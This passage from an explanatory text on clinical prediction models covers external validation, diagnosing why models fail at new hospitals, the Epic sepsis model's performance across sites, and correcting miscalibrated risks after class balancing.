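The results are consistent partly because the model uses local information without retraining. One input is the hospital's own transfusion rate for the planned operation from 2016 to 2019, before the test patients had surgery in 2020 and 2021. A hospital with a higher past rate therefore gets higher predicted risks. This requires a record of past cases, and the researchers excluded the 2% of operations for which the hospital had fewer than 50. A new hospital, or one where the operation is rare, could not use the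 model in the same way.

The results are stronger for the model's ranking of patients than for its predicted risks. The main report gives no O:E ratios or slopes and shows calibration only in supplementary plots. The thresholds were set to reach 96% sensitivity, and the middle half of the hospitals achieved between 95.8% and 96.0%. This close agreement suggests that each hospital's threshold was fitted to its own test results. A hospital using the model for the first time would have to choose a threshold before knowing the outcomes, so its sensitivity could be further from the target.

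The range for the middle half of hospitals also leaves out about 22 of the 45, including the worst. S-PATH's performance varied more among hospitals with fewer operations. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since small hospitals have fewer transfusions from which to measure performance, but a small hospital still has less reason to rely on the median.

### How often researchers test models elsewhere

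Tests on this scale are rare. The Tufts registry, a catalogue of prediction models for cardiovascular disease, lists 1,382 models published between 1990 and March 2015. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, searched for external validations of these models up to March 2017 and found none for 58% of them. They found no information on calibration in outside patients for 86% of the models. Some of the unvalidated models may have been validated since.

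The models that researchers did test usually ranked outside patients less well than the patients used to build them. The median AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Wessler and colleagues measured the loss as a share of the distance between the AUROC and 0.5, the value for guessing, and the median loss was 11%. The loss was about 10 percentage points smaller when the validation appeared in the same article as the model. Developers may choose more similar patients for their own tests or be less likely to publish a bad result.

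Results for a single model could vary widely. Researchers had tested a version of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, 94 times, and its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.90. Chance must account for part of this range, because half of all the validations in the review had 68 events or fewer, and with 68 events an AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.80. But chance variation of that size can hardly explain the whole range. Depending on which of the 94 tests a reader saw, the model could have looked useless or excellent.

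A newer review suggests that the gap remains. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, found 29 studies of models that predict delirium (sudden confusion) in hospital patients. Twenty-four studies reported an AUROC from internal validation, but only 12 reported one from external validation. Fifteen reported calibration, and three reported a decision curve.

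| Delirium study | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hur and colleagues, intensive care | 0.919 | 0.721 |
| Moon and colleagues, intensive care | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Rudolph and colleagues, general wards | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Contreras and colleagues, intensive care | 0.848 | 0.824 |
| Jung and colleagues, orthopaedic surgery | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The losses in AUROC range from none to severe, and a high internal AUROC did not prevent them. The two figures for Hur and colleagues come from different algorithms, each the best in its own test. The studies also defined delirium differently, from bedside assessments to billing codes, so a change in AUROC between hospitals may partly reflect a change in the definition.

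### Whether a model can ever be validated

Van Calster and colleagues conclude in their 2023 paper that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so we should expect a model's performance to vary, and a single external validation describes only one place and period. They reject pass marks such as an AUROC above 0.7 or 0.8, and they question journals that require "an external validation" with every new model, because this encourages researchers to look for one favourable result. Even good results from dozens of sites would not guarantee that the model will work at the next one.

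No model can meet this standard if it is taken literally, and a hospital still has to decide whether to use the model it has. Supporters of targeted validation reply that a model only has to work for the patients and setting it is intended for, and that a validation should be judged by how closely it matches them. If a model is meant for rural clinics, a good result at a university hospital gives it little support, and a bad result there is no reason to reject it.

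The Tufts data give this reply some support. The median loss of discrimination was 4% when the outside patients closely resembled those used to build the model, and 17% when they were only distantly related. The two positions also lead to much the same practice, since Van Calster and colleagues recommend validating a model locally before a hospital starts using it and monitoring it afterward. They differ mainly on whether a model can ever justifiably be called "validated", even for one setting.

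For a rare condition, however, the intended site often has too few events to settle the question alone. Suppose an invented hospital tests the model on 500 patients. The model expects 7 events and 10 occur, an O:E ratio of 1.43 with a 95% interval of 0.77 to 2.64. If the sites tested earlier had an average ratio of 1 and a τ of 0.3, the hospital can combine the two sources of evidence, giving its own result the weight

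τ² / (τ² + SE²) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.098) = 0.48

The combined estimate is 1.19, with an interval of about 0.78 to 1.81 if we treat the average and τ as known. This is more precise than the local result alone. With 5,000 patients and 100 events, the weight on the hospital's own result would rise to 0.90, and the other sites would have little influence. The calculation assumes that the hospital resembles the sites tested before. If the hospital uses a different scanner or defines the event differently, the result from its own ten events may be the better estimate.

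## Finding out why a model fails at a new site

Suppose a hospital tests a model and finds an O:E ratio of 1.5. The predicted risks are too low there, but the investigator cannot tell why from the ratio alone, and a correction that suits one cause can do harm if the real cause is another. The investigator should first rule out chance and overfitting, which have nothing to do with the site. With 20 expected events, a perfectly calibrated model can easily give an O:E ratio between 0.65 and 1.54. Internal validation should already have exposed any overfitting.

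After that, it makes sense to check the outcome, the predictors, the prevalence, the case mix and the treatment, in that order. The outcome and the predictors come first because staff can check them against patient records and equipment, and because errors in either can be mistaken for the other causes. The table shows the usual pattern when the condition is rare and the model was well calibrated at its original site.

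| Difference at the new site | O:E ratio | Slope | AUROC | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff record only some of the events | Below 1 | About 1 | About the same | Lower prevalence |
| Staff record events that did not happen | Above 1 | Below 1 | Lower | Higher prevalence plus overfitting |
| A predictor that raises risk always reads too high | Below 1 | About 1 | About the same | Lower prevalence |
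| A predictor has more random error | Below 1 | Below 1 | Lower | Overfitting |
| Only the prevalence is higher | Above 1 | About 1 | The same | A predictor that reads too low |
| Only the case mix differs | About 1 | About 1 | Higher or lower | A better or worse model |
| Doctors prevent events in high-risk patients | Below 1 | Below 1 | Lower | Overfitting or random error |

### Differences in the outcome

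Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has several official definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three of these definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
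| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |

There were 5,832 sepsis events under the Sepsis-3 definition and 2,366 under SEP-1. For the same number of expected events, the O:E ratio is therefore about 2.5 times as high under Sepsis-3, with the same model and patients. The AUROC was highest for SEP-1, even though the hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3. Under all three definitions, the ECE was larger than the sepsis rate, so the model's scores, which run from 0 to 100, are poor estimates of percentage risk.

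Sites that define an event the same way can still record it differently. If staff at a new site record only 60% of events and miss the rest at random, the invented population has 1,200 recorded events instead of 2,000. The O:E ratio falls to 0.6, while the slope and AUROC hardly change. A lower prevalence would produce the same pattern, but lowering the predicted risks here would be a mistake because the 800 patients whose events were missed are still ill.

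False records lower the AUROC more. If staff wrongly record the event in 1% of the 98,000 patients without it, they add 980 false events and the O:E ratio rises to 1.49. A third of the recorded events are then false, and the model would generally rank those patients no higher than others without the event, so an AUROC of 0.85 would fall to about 0.73.

The remedy is to read patient charts, but a random sample is inefficient for a rare condition. In the example with 800 missed events, 200 randomly chosen charts without a recorded event would contain only one or two of them. Reading the charts of patients with high predicted risks and no recorded event would find more.

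Sometimes the definition of the outcome changes along with the setting. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* tested a Dutch model for family doctors on patients from a teaching hospital, using an older definition under which 37% had sepsis. The O:E ratio was 1.4 for a simplified version of the model and 1.5 for the full one. These ratios can't separate the effect of the definition from the effect of moving from family practice to hospital.

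### Differences in the predictors

Measurement heterogeneity means that sites obtain the same predictor in different ways. The effect depends on whether the difference is constant or random.

Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each unit of a blood marker, and the new laboratory's kit reads 5 units too high. Every patient's predicted log-odds rise by 0.5, which multiplies the predicted odds by 1.65. The O:E ratio falls to about 0.6, but the calibration slope stays at 1 and the ranking of patients doesn't change.

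Random measurement error at a new site can lower the AUROC, the calibration slope and the O:E ratio. In an invented example, a model with one predictor has an AUROC of 0.86 at 2% prevalence. The predictor is normally distributed with the same variance in patients with and without the event. At the new site, a cruder instrument adds random error with half that variance. The AUROC falls to 0.81 and the slope to 0.67. The O:E ratio falls to about 0.7, even though the instrument reads too high as often as too low. This happens because, when risks are small, raising a patient's log-odds increases the predicted risk more than lowering them by the same amount reduces it.

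Missing values also carry information about the site. Doctors usually order a blood test because they suspect something, and a slow laboratory leaves more gaps in the data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied a model that gives unreliable scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. On the vendor's advice, they left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan but only 10% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

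Investigators can look for measurement problems by comparing each predictor's average, spread and share of missing values between sites, using only patients without the event. For a rare condition, this group includes nearly all patients, so the comparison is precise even when there are too few events to estimate a slope.

### Prevalence shift

A pure prevalence shift changes only the proportions of patients with and without the condition, not what either group looks like, so Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. Let D be the event, x the patient's measurements and π the prevalence. At any site,

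P(D | x) / P(no D | x) = [P(x | D) / P(x | no D)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The left side is the patient's odds of the event. The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common these measurements are in patients with the event than in patients without it. Under prevalence shift it is the same at both sites, so it cancels when we divide the equation for the new site by the equation for the old one:

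new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Suppose the invented model comes from a site with 2% prevalence and a second site has a prevalence of 10%. The prevalence odds are 1/49 and 1/9, so the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 49/9, or about 5.4. For a patient with a predicted risk of 5%, this raises the odds from 1/19 to about 0.287, which is a risk of about 22%.

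Without this correction, clinicians who act at a predicted risk of 5% will miss patients with predicted risks between about 1% and 5%, whose actual risks are between 5% and 22%. The model still ranks patients as well as before, but the 5% cut-off is too high.

The correction adds the same amount, ln(49/9) = 1.69, to every patient's log-odds. At the second site, the uncorrected model would therefore have a calibration intercept of 1.69, a slope of 1 and an unchanged AUROC. If the model was well calibrated at the first site with a Brier score of 0.0180, it would predict about 2,650 events per 100,000 patients at the second, giving an O:E ratio of about 3.8. This ratio is less than the fivefold difference in prevalence because the additional patients with the event tend to have higher predicted risks.

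### Case mix and covariate shift

The second site could also have a prevalence of 10% because it sees older and sicker patients. Statisticians call this covariate shift if patients with the same measurements have the same risk at both sites and only the mix of measurements differs. A well-calibrated model then remains well calibrated, so 5% of the patients with a predicted risk of 5% still have the condition.

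| Predicted risk (invented numbers) | Actual risk if only the prevalence changed | Actual risk if only the case mix changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 22% | 5% |
| 20% | 58% | 20% |

Applying the prevalence formula to a site where only the case mix had changed would therefore miscalibrate a good model. A patient with an actual risk of about 1% would get a predicted risk of 5%, and clinicians would act on it. Among patients with that prediction, they would take about 103 needless actions for each needed one, instead of 19.

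A hospital can't tell covariate shift from prevalence shift by its prevalence alone, but it usually can by comparing the prevalence with the average predicted risk. At the second site, that average would be about 10% under covariate shift, matching the prevalence, but only about 2.7% under prevalence shift. An average between these values suggests a mixture of causes. Hospitals should make this comparison before correcting anything.

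Covariate shift changes the AUROC, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank. In the data from Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The emergency department sent the patient home in two thirds of all visits, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Leaving out these easy cases lowers the AUROC without any change to the model. A hospital that tested the model only on admitted patients might wrongly conclude that it had failed.

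### Predicting from causes or from effects

Investigators can sometimes predict which performance measure will change at a new site. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that this depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or result from it.

Age and cholesterol help to cause a future heart attack. A heart attack that has already begun causes chest pain and an abnormal ECG. Van Amsterdam defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. In prognosis the causes are usually the predictors, so a change in case mix is a covariate shift. In diagnosis the cause is usually the disease, so it is a prevalence shift. Two theorems follow:

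- If the predictors cause the outcome, a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated, as long as the new site has no kinds of patient that were absent from the old one. Its AUROC can change.
- If the outcome causes the predictors, sensitivity and specificity stay the same at every threshold, and so does the AUROC. Calibration changes.

When a third factor causes both a predictor and the outcome, neither calibration nor discrimination is guaranteed to hold at a new site. For example, smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so a model that predicts cancer from yellow fingers could lose both calibration and discrimination at a site with fewer smokers.

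Van Amsterdam illustrated the theorems with simulated patients in a screening programme, a family practice and a hospital. In the diagnostic version, the prevalence was 20%, 33% or 50% depending on the setting, but a single marker had the same distribution in all three among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it. In the prognostic version, the settings differed in their distribution of true risks. For each version, Van Amsterdam trained a model in each setting and tested it in all three, which gave 18 results in total. The prognostic models kept their calibration while their AUROC changed, and the diagnostic models did the opposite. The simulated data satisfied the theorems' assumptions exactly, so the results don't show how often real sites behave this way.

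Van Amsterdam tested the theory on real models, using 1,170 validation studies with suitable data on 342 cardiovascular models in the Tufts registry. The test measured the change in AUROC as a share of the original AUROC's distance from 0.5. The variance of this change was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1), which agrees with the theory's prediction that AUROC is more stable for diagnosis.

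The evidence is thin, however. Only 16 of the validation studies tested diagnostic models, of which there were 11. Many of the prognostic studies tested the same few models, so they were not independent. The registry had no numerical data on calibration, so half of the theory went untested. Whether a model is diagnostic is also only a rough proxy for whether it predicts from effects, because diagnostic models often include causes such as age. As van Amsterdam acknowledges, systematic reviews have found that the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests do vary with prevalence.

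Under this theory, van Amsterdam argues, unchanged calibration and AUROC at a new site suggest that the sites hardly differed, so they are weak evidence that the model would still work after a real change. For a diagnostic model, a stable AUROC is stronger evidence if calibration changed, because that change suggests the sites did differ.

Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, are more doubtful that calibration carries over in prognosis. A model includes only some of the causes of a disease, and the others also differ between populations. Their example is APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In their simplified account, people develop the disease if they have certain causes that every case requires, plus either the variant or an alternative cause.

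In the first population, 25% of people carry the variant, 15% have an alternative cause and 30% have the further causes. The prevalence is 10.9%, and carriers have a risk of 30%. In the second population, the three shares are 30%, 20% and 40%, the prevalence is 17.6%, and carriers have a risk of 40%. Someone who knew only the prevalence in the second population could estimate the carriers' risk there in three ways.

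| Method | What must stay the same | Estimated risk for carriers (actual: 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the old risks unchanged | The risk of people with a given test result | 30% |
| Correct for prevalence | Sensitivity and specificity | 43% |
| Proportional odds | Nothing, but the odds of all three causes rise by the same factor | 38% |

Using the old risks unchanged assumes that the populations differ only in how many people carry the variant. The usual prevalence correction, Bayes' rule, assumes that prognostic sensitivity and specificity both stay fixed, but Sadatsafavi and colleagues found no simple, biologically plausible way for that to happen. They then simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several scenarios, and no method was always best. When the causes tended to rise together, as they might where poverty increases both smoking and high blood pressure, correcting for prevalence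 worked better than leaving the risks unchanged, and proportional odds worked better still.

That last result is partly built into the simulation, which moved the causes together as the method assumes. The analysis also covers only a single yes-or-no marker, but its main point still applies to larger models. Sadatsafavi and colleagues ask whether diet, pollution and access to care are the same everywhere for people with equal QRISK3 predictors. Van Amsterdam accepts that calibration can fail when causes outside the model differ. They agree on the mathematics but disagree about what to assume when nobody has measured the other causes.

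### Six surgical cohorts

A study of real patients suggests that those other causes can matter a great deal. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) used data from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan on patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at one hospital to predict recurrence within five years and tested them at the others, separately for patients who had surgery alone and those who also had chemotherapy.

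Models were better calibrated when the training and test hospitals had similar outcomes. The rank correlation between the ICI and the difference in the two hospitals' five-year recurrence-free survival was 0.80 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. Five-year recurrence-free survival after surgery alone was 22% at Johns Hopkins, 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz. Models trained at Johns Hopkins had an ICI below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz.

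Part of this correlation is automatic, since the ICI can't be much smaller than the gap between the average predicted risk and the observed frequency. The error in Graz is more informative because it was almost as large as the 40-percentage-point difference in recurrence rates between Johns Hopkins and Graz. This suggests that the models' seven predictors, such as the number and size of the tumours, explained little of the difference. Bertsimas and colleagues use the term "concept shift" for a change in the link between predictors and outcome, and suggest differences in care and tumour genetics as possible reasons for it.

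They propose that a hospital choosing between published models should prefer one from a place with a similar outcome rate. This is a sensible first filter, but a model that passes it may still not be useful. The model from Graz was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, where recurrence was also less common, but its predicted risks there ranged only from about 20% to 45%, and its net benefit was hardly better than that of treating everyone. For rare conditions, hospitals should compare the ratio of outcome rates. Rates of 1% and 3% differ by only two percentage points, but a model from one site could be wrong by a factor of three at the other.

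### Changes in treatment

Treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a new site gives everyone with a predicted risk of 5% or more a drug that halves their risk. In the invented population, events above the threshold fall from 1,400 to 700, while the 600 below it still occur. The O:E ratio is 0.65, the slope is below 1, and Rule 1's sensitivity drops from 70% to 54%. The model still correctly predicts what would happen without the drug. If the hospital lowered the predicted risks to fit the new data, doctors might stop treating the patients the drug protects.

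The investigator needs treatment records to recognise this pattern. If the O:E ratio is low only among treated patients, treatment is probably the cause, because a faulty instrument would affect treated and untreated patients alike.

Newer treatment can also come with higher risks. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models that predict lung inflammation after radiotherapy for lung cancer. One of them, QUANTEC, uses only the average radiation dose to the lungs. Its formula gives a risk of about 7% at 9.9 gray, the average dose in the new data, but 178 of the 580 patients (31%) developed the condition. To explain the higher rate, Chen and colleagues point to changes in radiotherapy technique and the addition of chemotherapy and immunotherapy. Selection may also have contributed, because the study excluded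 patients without follow-up scans, and patients with breathing trouble may be more likely to have scans.

The same paper shows why an investigation should check measurements before prevalence. Chen and colleagues built a new model and tested it on 100 patients at a second hospital. The AUROC was 0.72, close to the 0.71 at the first, and the slope was 1.13, but the intercept was −1.04, so the predicted risks were much too high. Prevalence explains only part of this, although the pattern looks like a prevalence shift. The condition was only slightly less common at the second hospital, at 25% against 31%, which by the prevalence formula would give an intercept of just −0.28.

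One of the model's predictors is V30, the share of the lungs that receives at least 30 gray. The paper's patient table gives an average V30 of 19.7% at the second hospital, but an average V20, the share that receives at least 20 gray, of 16.8%. V30 can't exceed V20, because any tissue that receives 30 gray has also received 20. Either the table or the data must contain an error, and someone should find it before adjusting the predicted risks.

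### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a logistic regression model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic had used data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

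Karandeep Singh's team at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. The AUROC was only 0.63, and calibration was poor. At a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of patients, with a positive predictive value of 12%, and missed 67% of those with sepsis. A higher threshold would reduce false positives for doctors and nurses, as Epic replied, but it would also miss more cases and would not change the AUROC.

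The first suspected cause was the definition of the outcome. As Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US government agencies. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

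The predictors were the second possible cause of the failure, because they included antibiotic orders, which show that a doctor already suspects an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, 0.62 with only the scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47 with only those from before clinicians began tests or treatment. The positive predictive value in this last analysis was 5%, so a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than any other.

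The fall to 0.47 may exaggerate the problem because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and untreated patients had more time to reach a high one. Even so, most of the model's apparent skill came after clinicians had acted. A model that relies on doctors' orders also depends on habits that differ between hospitals.

Another study, published in 2023, tested the original model at nine networked hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for each hospital.

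| Hospital | Sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The model did worst at the two hospitals with the most sepsis. A change in prevalence alone would have left the AUROC unchanged, so something else must differ. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that performance was also worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. This would be a difference in case mix, but the pattern comes largely from two hospitals, and the other seven show no clear trend. Patel and colleagues combined these results with the two Michigan studies and calculated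 an average AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range. Their review did not collect calibration results.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, though more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. They compared its performance across the four health systems at the score cutoff that would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

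| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to find 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was better at every site than the original, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same visits. But the differences between sites remain large, and prevalence alone can't explain them. After exclusions, 4.1% of the Michigan visits and 1.8% of the MetroHealth visits involved sepsis. If the sites had differed only in prevalence, MetroHealth's positive predictive value would have been about 6%, but it was 20%. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections present on arrival than those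 that begin in hospital. At MetroHealth, 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

The outcome is also still a concern, because Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. The alerts were live during the study, so they could have prompted the orders that led to a patient being recorded as a case. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. Wong and colleagues show calibration only in supplementary plots, and the score needed to find 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could therefore get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more cases.

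## Correcting miscalibrated risks

A hospital can correct a model's predicted risks without rebuilding the model, but some of the errors it finds will have been there from the start. When a condition is rare, many developers balance the training data, so that half of the patients the model learns from have the event. There are four common ways to do this:

- Undersampling discards patients without the event at random. From the 100,000 invented patients, a developer would keep all 2,000 events but only 2,000 of the other 98,000 patients.
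- Oversampling copies patients with the event, here until each of them appears 49 times.
- SMOTE creates artificial patients with the event, each at a random point between the measurements of two similar real ones.
- Class weights leave the data alone but count each event 49 times when fitting the model.

### What balancing does to predicted risks

In the invented population, balancing raises the odds of the event from 1/49 to 1. This is an artificial prevalence shift, so it multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 49.

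| True risk (invented numbers) | Predicted risk after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 20% | 92% |

Clinicians who act at a predicted risk of 5% would now act on anyone with a true risk above about 0.11%. Among patients at that true risk, they would act needlessly about 930 times for each time action was needed, instead of the 19 times they accept.

Balancing appeals to developers because it raises sensitivity at the customary 50% threshold. But a predicted risk of 50% from the balanced model corresponds to a true risk of 2%, and a developer could find much the same patients by lowering the threshold of an unbalanced model.

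After random undersampling or oversampling, dividing the predicted odds by 49 corrects the average predicted risk without requiring new patients. It doesn't restore the discarded patients or undo overfitting to the copied ones. SMOTE is harder to reverse because its artificial patients may not resemble real patients with the event.

In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) used simulation to measure the harm done by balancing training data. Their 18 scenarios varied the prevalence (50%, 20% or 2%), the number of predictors (8 or 16) and the number of training patients (half, equal to or twice the recommended number). For each scenario they generated 2,000 datasets and built 30 models on each, using six algorithms, each with no balancing and with four balancing methods. They tested every model on new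 data that had not been rebalanced and was ten times the size of the training set.

The table gives median results at 2% prevalence with 8 predictors and 1,797 training patients, about 36 of whom had the event. Each cell lists the AUROC, then the calibration slope.

| Algorithm | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.54 | 0.84, 0.72 | 0.84, 0.62 |
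| Support vector machine | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.84, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.14 | 0.80, 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.78, 0.63 | 0.82, 1.18 | 0.81, 0.53 | 0.80, 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.82, 0.84 | 0.79, 0.52 | 0.76, 0.25 | 0.78, 0.22 |

Balancing never improved how well logistic regression ranked patients, and it made XGBoost's ranking worse. Nearly all balanced models overestimated risk. For logistic regression, balancing raised the Brier score from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19, far worse than the score from assigning every patient a 2% risk. The unbalanced models were right on average, but their calibration curves varied widely between datasets because there were so few events.

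Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated every model by shifting all its log-odds by the same amount. This corrected the average risk but left the slopes unchanged, so XGBoost with SMOTE still had a slope of 0.22. After this correction, balancing led to better calibration in only a few cases, all with random forests or support vector machines. The researchers conclude that recalibration often could not undo the harm from balancing. But they tested only the simplest form of recalibration, and correcting the slope as well might have repaired more of the harm.

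The evidence for balancing comes mainly from those two algorithms. Undersampling raised the support vector machine's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 and gave it a good calibration slope. Plain logistic regression did just as well without discarding anyone's data, but the simulated predictors were normally distributed, which suits logistic regression better than many real datasets would.

Balancing had similar effects on real data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The median change in AUROC after balancing was between −0.002 and −0.01, while Brier scores typically worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. In a dataset where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling moved an XGBoost model's calibration intercept from −0.20 to −3.42, a shift of −3.22, which is close to the −3.18 that the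 prevalence formula predicts.

The one clear gain in AUROC came from a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, using 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing, to equal numbers of patients with and without the event. They note that milder ratios might do less harm, and they did not study how well recalibration would correct the balanced models.

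A developer who still undersamples should record the original prevalence, reverse the resulting shift in predicted risks, and check calibration on data with the natural share of events.

### Risks that come in steps

Some newer models give coarse risks because of how they calculate them. These models learn from hospital records written as sequences of tokens, each a code for something like a laboratory result or a prescription. To estimate a patient's risk, the model generates many possible continuations of the record and calculates the share in which the event occurs.

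With 20 simulated futures, a predicted risk can only be 0, 5%, 10% and so on. Suppose such a model is perfectly calibrated apart from this sampling. A patient with a true risk of 2% has a 33% chance of a predicted risk of 5% or more, and a patient with a true risk of 5% has a 36% chance of a predicted risk of 0. Rule 1 would therefore select a third of the patients at 2% and miss more than a third of those at 5%.

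Generating more futures helps, but slowly, and it takes a lot of computation. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* that even 100 futures are too few for an outcome that affects 1 in 10,000 patients. A patient at ten times the average risk would get a higher score than an average patient less than 10% of the time. When they reproduced an earlier study's method, generating the futures took more than 1,500 hours on high-end graphics processors.

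They propose two estimators that use information the model already produces. Before choosing each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, including the one for the event. Suppose that in one simulated future these probabilities are 1%, 2% and 0.5% at three successive steps, and the event does not occur. Simple counting scores this future as 0. The two estimators are:

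- SCOPE adds the probabilities up to the point where the event or the end of the time window occurs. Here the sum is 3.5%.
- REACH prevents the model from choosing the event and calculates the chance that it would have occurred at one step or another. Here that is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995, or about 3.47%.

SCOPE and REACH both agree with simple counting when averaged over many futures. Solo and colleagues proved that REACH never varies more from sample to sample than counting or SCOPE. But REACH requires the model to regenerate the rest of any future in which the event occurred, though this takes little computation when events are rare. SCOPE needs no extra futures and can estimate many outcomes at once, but its sum can exceed 100%.

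The researchers tested both on 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records from Boston, and on 10 of the same outcomes at the University of Chicago. They measured how much text the model had to generate to stay within 0.01 of the AUROC from counting 100 futures. The median reduction was 2.5-fold to 3.4-fold. For very high sodium and very low potassium, two of the rare outcomes, it was more than 80-fold in MIMIC-IV. Admission to intensive care showed no reduction in MIMIC-IV, probably because earlier entries in the record usually signal the admission.

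SCOPE and REACH estimate the model's own probability more precisely. If the model learned the wrong risks, or came from a site with a different prevalence, both methods will reproduce that error, and the hospital still needs to recalibrate.

### Five corrections

The table lists the usual corrections, starting with the one that needs the least local data.

| Correction | What it takes from local data | What it can repair |
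|---|---|---|
| Reset to local prevalence | The prevalence only | A prevalence shift |
| Intercept only | One number, from patients' predicted risks and outcomes | Risks that are too high or too low on average |
| Intercept and slope | Two numbers | The same, plus risks that are too extreme or too close together |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase-shaped curve | Any error that depends only on the predicted risk |
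| Refitting | A new weight for every predictor | Predictors that matter more or less than before, and poor ranking |

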